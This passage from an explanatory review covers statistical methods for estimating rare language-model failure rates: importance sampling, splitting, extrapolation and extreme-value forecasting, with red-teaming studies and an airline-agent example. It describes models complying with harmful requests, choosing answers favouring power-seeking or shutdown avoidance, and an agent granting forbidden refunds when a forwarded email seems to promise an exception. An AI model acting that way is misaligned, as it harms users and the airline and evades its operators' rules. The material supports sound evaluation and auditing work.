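The estimate is right on average however the researcher sorts the replies, because the original model writes every word and copying does not change the expected total weight of the replies that grow from any beginning. Poor sorting only makes the estimate less precise. For example, a failure that develops late from an apparent refusal would have a weight of 0.0196, which is 49 times the weight of the other failures. Copies share their beginnings, so 50 copies of two partial replies are less informative than 50 independent ones. If none of the first 100 replies leans toward a refund, which happens 13% of the time, the researcher has nothing to copy.

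Liu and colleagues tested their method, Weighted Ensemble, on a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, a classifier rated about 1.24 in 100,000 continuations as toxic, based on 13 toxic stories in roughly a million. Each method got 14,336 samples, and the researchers repeated the test with 40 random seeds:

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that found nothing |
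|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, sorted by internal signals, later by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, sorted by toxicity only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| The method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |

The last method, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), combines both ideas. It learns to steer partial replies toward the target and uses weights to correct for the steering. Liu and colleagues place *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* in the same broad class of methods that change how the model writes. Four of them released that preprint in August 2026.

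Sorting by the model's internal signals helped because the first words of a story rarely look toxic, even if the story is likely to become toxic. But the gain over direct sampling was small. Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 per 100,000, so the best version of Weighted Ensemble saved about half the samples. The methods in the other three rows have larger standard deviations than direct sampling would, but they would still find a failure far more often, because 84% of direct samples of this size contain no failures.

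The evidence from a larger model is also mixed. The researchers used requests from all six StrongREJECT categories, with 1,024 samples per estimate, but their main results for Llama 3.1 8B cover only three. Weighted Ensemble came closest to the reference in all three, but two of the reference rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, which are easy to measure directly. Its estimates varied between runs at least as much as direct estimates would have. Of the three, it had a clear advantage only for requests about illegal goods, where the reference rate was 0.25%, and that comparison is based on five runs.

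Weighted Ensemble is more useful when the definition of a failure changes, as it often does once people start reading outputs closely. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. From the old samples, one version of Weighted Ensemble estimated 28.5. Angell and colleagues' method estimated 12.1, because its variant had been chosen to produce the narrower kind of failure and rarely produced the newly included ones.

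### Measuring what fine-tuning has suppressed

Developers often train a model further to make a particular failure rarer, and then need to know whether the training worked. If they test 2,000 outputs from each version and find no failures in either, they can't tell. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied this problem with coding models based on Qwen3 8B. In their main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret codes without revealing information through its running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, which can leak the secret.

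ALE uses a series of variants, arranged on a scale from the models of interest to ones that fail often. It chooses a variant without judging any outputs, then judges about 1,000 outputs from that variant and makes two estimates from the same batch. One is the usual importance sampling estimate. The other extends a straight line from the variant back to the model of interest:

ln(target rate) = ln(variant's rate) − distance × slope

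Estimating the slope normally requires measurements from several variants, as in Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. Reichherzer and colleagues show that one batch is enough. The token probabilities give the rate at which each failing output becomes less likely along the scale, and the average of these rates over the failures is the slope of the line at that point. In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at a distance of 4.5 from the model before fine-tuning. If the slope were 2, the failure rate before fine-tuning would be 12.1% × e^(−9), or about 1.5 in 100,000.

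For 37 of 41 targets, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. Importance sampling also worked well on short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, but it sometimes failed badly on longer code. The table shows five of the 12 longer targets, with each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is a perfect result. *Coverage* is the share of the original's observed failures whose exact code also appeared among the variant's failures.

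| Directly measured rate | Coverage | Straight-line estimate | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.009% | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

The first two rows show both errors from the airline example. In one, importance sampling missed the original's typical failures and put the rate about 75 times too low. In the other, one rare failure with a large weight raised the estimate to 11 times the direct figure, which is based on only five failures.

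The straight-line estimate avoids the largest errors, but it depends on the log failure rate continuing to fall steadily. It was off by a factor of five in one row and eight in another. An auditor can't calculate coverage without the direct samples that the method is supposed to replace. But comparing the two estimates takes no extra work, and a large gap is a reason to check further before trusting either. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one base model and short pieces of code, so their results may not carry over to an agent's long transcripts.

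### Which outputs to read closely

With importance sampling or splitting, a person can check much of the estimate by reading a few outputs, because each flagged output adds its weight to the total and a few often account for most of it. In the illegal goods test, Angell and colleagues' method found an average of four harmful replies among 1,024. The harmful replies had an effective sample size of 1.0, so one reply practically determined each estimate. An auditor could read all four in two hours.

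The flagged outputs with the largest weights are also the ones where a false alarm distorts the estimate most. In the airline example, a genuine failure has a weight of 0.002 or 0.01, but a refusal has a weight of 1.85 because the original model refuses more often than the variant does. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 100 replies, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.1% to almost 2%. Reading a random selection of the flagged replies would probably miss this error, since about 46 of them are genuine failures.

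The auditor should therefore sort the flagged outputs by weight and read from the heaviest down until the unread ones could hardly change the result. A random sample of the rest, with each sampled output counted as several, can check for the judge's smaller errors. The auditor also needs to read some unflagged outputs, because weighting does not recover failures the judge missed.

None of this reveals a kind of failure that the variant never wrote. To look for such gaps, the auditor can take known failures of the original model, perhaps from incident reports or earlier audits, and calculate the weight each would have had. A very large weight means that the variant would hardly ever have produced that failure, so the estimate probably leaves out others like it. The auditor also needs to check the weights of failures found only in the variant. If they are tiny, the original would almost never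 write those failures, however alarming they look.

### What outside auditors can do

An outside auditor often can't calculate these weights. Importance sampling requires the probability of every token under both models, and making a variant usually requires access to the original model's internals. Anyone can get both for an open model. For a closed model, the auditor could define the failure, have the developer run the calculation, and then read the outputs with the largest weights. The auditor would still depend on the developer's numbers and choice of variant.

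Splitting requires less access to the model. Weighted Ensemble, a splitting method, can sort partial replies using only an outside judge's scores, so it doesn't need token probabilities. The auditor must still be able to pause a reply and continue it several times from the same point. In the story test, the version that used only the judge's scores was less precise than direct sampling.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and finished replies. It applies splitting to the prompts. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, makes small changes to them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and after three rounds 20% of the current prompts produce replies that exceed the target, the estimated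 rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. The researchers used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies.

The method needs a behavior that comes in degrees, such as length, because it must measure which prompts come closer to producing the behavior. It would be harder to apply to a passport leak, which either happens or does not. The prompts are also artificial token strings generated with the help of another model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their rates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often real users would see the behavior.

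## Can failure rates be extrapolated to deployment scale?

A failure that occurs once in a million replies has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. If the 10,000 tests contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Importance sampling can measure rarer failures, but only for prompts that someone has already written. It also deliberately produces many failures, which could be dangerous if they are severe, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out. Extrapolation avoids both problems by measuring how close a model comes to failure in a small sample and extending the pattern to deployment scale.

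### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the behavior in question. A query that draws a harmful reply one time in 100 and a query that does so one time in a billion will usually both look safe in a test with a single reply. Their elicitation probabilities show which one is closer to failing. The method has five steps:

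1. Draw m queries at random from the kind of traffic expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Unlike p, the score has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for about one query in 1,000, the second highest for two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b.
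5. For n future queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a, and p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores. They base this choice on an analogy with the regular fall in a model's prediction error during training, but do not prove that the assumption must hold.

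Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. This makes a projection easy to work out by hand if the probabilities are written as powers of ten. Suppose the airline's auditor estimates elicitation probabilities for 1,000 customer messages, where the behavior is granting a forbidden refund. The fitted line gives 10^−5 for one message in 100 and 10^−3 for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6, and the forecast keeps multiplying it by 0.6:

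| Number of messages | Exponent | Probability for the worst message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 22% |

If the auditor had collected one reply to each of the 1,000 messages, almost certainly none would have granted a forbidden refund. Yet the worst of a million messages is forecast to get a forbidden refund more than a fifth of the time. The same line gives the share of messages above any chosen elicitation probability, and for 10% that share is about one in 140,000. Averaging over the whole tail gives about nine forbidden refunds per million messages, and nearly nine in ten of those refunds come from messages rarer than one in 1,000.

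The projection is sensitive to the highest scores. If the line had given 0.03% instead of 0.1% for one message in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 messages would be 1.8% instead of 8.3%. If it had given 0.3%, the forecast would be 23%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behavior. The first was giving instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each substance and tested four Anthropic models. The second was choosing a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Here, 100,000 system prompts served as the queries. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company gives a model, such as to act as a health assistant.

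In most tests, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Top-ten line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
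| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous reply, up to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of the forecasts for dangerous instructions from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these errors probably concern tiny probabilities, where even a factor of 1,000 makes little practical difference. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so they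 tended to err on the cautious side.

The errors for misaligned answers are small partly because some cases were easy, as a system prompt in the evaluation set had already made the model favor the misaligned answer. Developers need forecasts when no prompt in the set has done this, and in those cases the new method's average error in the probability itself rose from 0.05 to 0.14. The bell-curve method's error rose from 0.12 to 0.18, so the new method's advantage shrank. The two methods did about equally well on averages and other summaries over ten questions.

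The main tests for dangerous instructions also used a substitute for the real behavior. They measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a model can calculate this without generating replies. Angell and colleagues criticize this shortcut and suggest using importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful reply. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with actual replies, sampling at least 100 per query and counting those that contained the key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability would stay the same. But this test extended to only 10,000 queries, and with 100 replies per query, the lowest measurable probability above zero was 1%, so very large errors were not possible.

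The forecasts also helped choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a better one and a cheaper one that could produce more prompts on the same budget. Choosing by forecast gave the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the right choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

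### Extending a trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from one model to another instead of from few queries to many. Their method, *Logit Path Extrapolation*, estimates how often a model complies with a single harmful request, and it needs a less safe variant of that model. They used Qwen3 4B and a version of it modified to remove the internal signal that leads to refusals.

Before choosing each token, both models calculate *logits*, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities. The method blends them:

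blended logits = α × original's logits + (1 − α) × variant's logits

At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the variant. The researchers start at α = 0.95 and lower α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until at least half the replies at a step comply. They then raise α again, sampling up to 100 replies per step, until none comply. Finally, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

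Suppose the blended model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.5, 6% at 0.6 and 1.2% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of five with each step of 0.1. Extrapolating three more steps to the original model at α = 1 gives 1.2% / 125, or about one in 10,000. The auditor can make this estimate without observing any failures of the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer replies, or rollouts, than direct sampling, but this figure is for sorting prompts, not for estimating rates to a given precision. They took requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, with which the original model never complied in 100 replies, and tested how well each method separated those that drew at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those that drew none. Sorting prompts this way helps in deciding which ones to investigate, but estimates can rank prompts correctly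 and still all be ten times too high.

The researchers warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern and may break down in other settings. It could do so if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the airline's original agent grants a forbidden refund as a goodwill gesture once in 10,000 replies, and cites an invented rule once in a million. The less safe variant cites an invented rule half the time but grants goodwill refunds no more often than the original. Nearly all the failures that the auditor sees in the blended models will then involve invented rules, and extrapolating the line will give a rate of one in a million, when the true rate is about 100 times higher. Importance sampling has the same weakness.

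### When the tail does not continue the pattern

Both methods assume that the observed pattern continues beyond the data. For forecasts across queries, Schwarzer and Niekum divide this into two assumptions: the tail is straight on the chosen scale, and the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will produce the highest probabilities in deployment. An error in the second assumption is more dangerous, because the data can fit the line perfectly while the forecast is far too low.

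Suppose the airline has a safer agent. The line now gives a forbidden-refund probability of 10^−10 for the worst of 100 messages and 10^−8 for the worst of 1,000, so each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies the exponent by 0.8. At that rate, the probability for the worst of 100,000 messages is about one in 130,000, and the forecast is less than one forbidden refund per billion messages. But one message in 20,000 contains a forwarded email in which an airline employee seems to promise an exception, and the agent pays 90% of the time when it sees one.

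| | Ordinary messages | Messages with a forwarded promise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| Expected number among 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Expected number in a billion | about a billion | 50,000 |
| Forbidden refunds in a billion messages | less than 1 | 45,000 |

A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing no forwarded promise. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages and carry no information about messages with forwarded promises. More precise measurements or a better curve would not help. To have a 95% chance of including at least one forwarded promise, the auditor needs about 60,000 messages. The rule of three therefore still applies to kinds of message. A sample of 1,000 can show only that a kind it doesn't contain makes up less than about 0.3% of the total.

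Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and estimated the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 44 prompts for each forecast. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some of the larger sample sizes they checked. At the worst sample size for each model, the highest real probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. These ratios may not apply to other behaviors, because each forecast used few prompts and the study measured only offensive first words.

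Forecasts can also be too high, as they were on average for several other measures taken from WildChat, such as reply length. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these measures have a ceiling, which the real values approach while the forecast line continues past it. They also show that the method's way of assigning a rarity to each of the top ten scores tends to raise forecasts even when the tail is perfectly straight. This fits the finding that forecasts of dangerous instructions were more often too high than too low.

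Checking from the data whether the tail is straight takes far more than ten scores. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the *tail index*, a number that is zero for the type of tail Jones and colleagues assume, positive for heavier tails and negative for tails with a ceiling. The standard error of an estimate of the index is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of scores in the tail. With ten scores it is about 0.3, too large to distinguish the three types unless the tail is extreme. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes about 1,570 tail scores per model, or 31,400 prompts per model if the tail is the top 5%.

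Zhou's own tests of the toxicity of four models' replies show how a small sample can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009. The curve had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test every time in the pilot, so a good fit is little protection against too small a sample. In the larger sample, toxicity scores bunched up near their maximum of 1, which made the tails look heavy. After Zhou rescaled the scores to remove the ceiling, the top 1% had tail indexes between −0.18 and 0, close to the assumed type, which gives some support for the straight line. However, no curve of this family fitted a second measure, based on how improbable each reply was.

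Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They trained a small model to keep a password secret, using the forecast error as the quantity to reduce. On new passwords, the squared error fell about 60-fold, whereas correcting the forecasts without changing the model reduced it less than sixfold. A version of the training that barely changed the model reduced the error about threefold on toxic WildChat prompts. The training needs large samples that already contain the rare kinds of query, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that nobody has collected.

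### Checking a forecast

The most direct way to check a forecast is to compare it with a larger held-out sample. An auditor with elicitation probabilities for 100,000 messages can make a forecast from a random 1,000 and compare it with the other 99,000. The held-out messages test the forecast at more than one scale, since the tenth highest of 99,000 probabilities is roughly what the highest of 9,900 would be. Repeating this with many random splits shows how much the forecast depends on which messages were in the small sample. The auditor should decide how many of the highest probabilities to use before seeing the results. Zhou found an apparent difference between two models at one of five possible cutoffs, but it disappeared at the neighboring ones.

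A held-out sample can't validate a forecast for more queries than the sample contains. Jones and colleagues never tested extrapolation beyond a factor of 1,000, because larger tests were too expensive, but they expect the method to work for billions of queries, which means extending the line on a logarithmic plot only slightly. That is true if the tail is smooth, but each tenfold increase also brings in kinds of query that are ten times rarer, and a successful test at 100,000 queries provides no evidence about a kind that appears once in ten million. Their tests also drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they don't show what happens when users change what they ask.

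After release, the auditor can compare the forecast with real traffic, as OpenAI did with its simulated conversations. Eshra and colleagues note that such simulations lose resolution when a behavior is rare enough, but real traffic soon provides many more messages. The forecast of nine forbidden refunds per million messages implies about 90 in the first ten million, and 500 confirmed cases would refute it. If the forecast for the safer agent were right, the first million messages would have less than a 0.1% chance of containing a forbidden refund, so one confirmed case would be strong evidence of a group that the evaluation missed. Finding none is informative only if the monitoring would have caught one. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use and updating the forecast as it rises.

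Only ten queries determine the line, so an auditor can read all ten, with a sample of the replies to each, in about a day. The auditor should first check that the flagged replies are really failures, since a refusal that contains the key word would wrongly raise the forecast. The auditor should also look for failures that the score misses. In the password experiment, the score measured only the chance that the reply would begin with the password. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model that had not had their training, 388 revealed the password, and 170 of those did so only later in the reply.

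Finally, the auditor should check what the ten queries have in common. If nine of them are about canceled flights, the line mostly forecasts failures on canceled flights, and other topics may need separate samples. Reading the queries may also suggest a trigger that the sample doesn't contain. An auditor who notices that the agent gives in when customers mention earlier promises could write messages that include a forwarded email and discover the 90% failure rate after a few replies.
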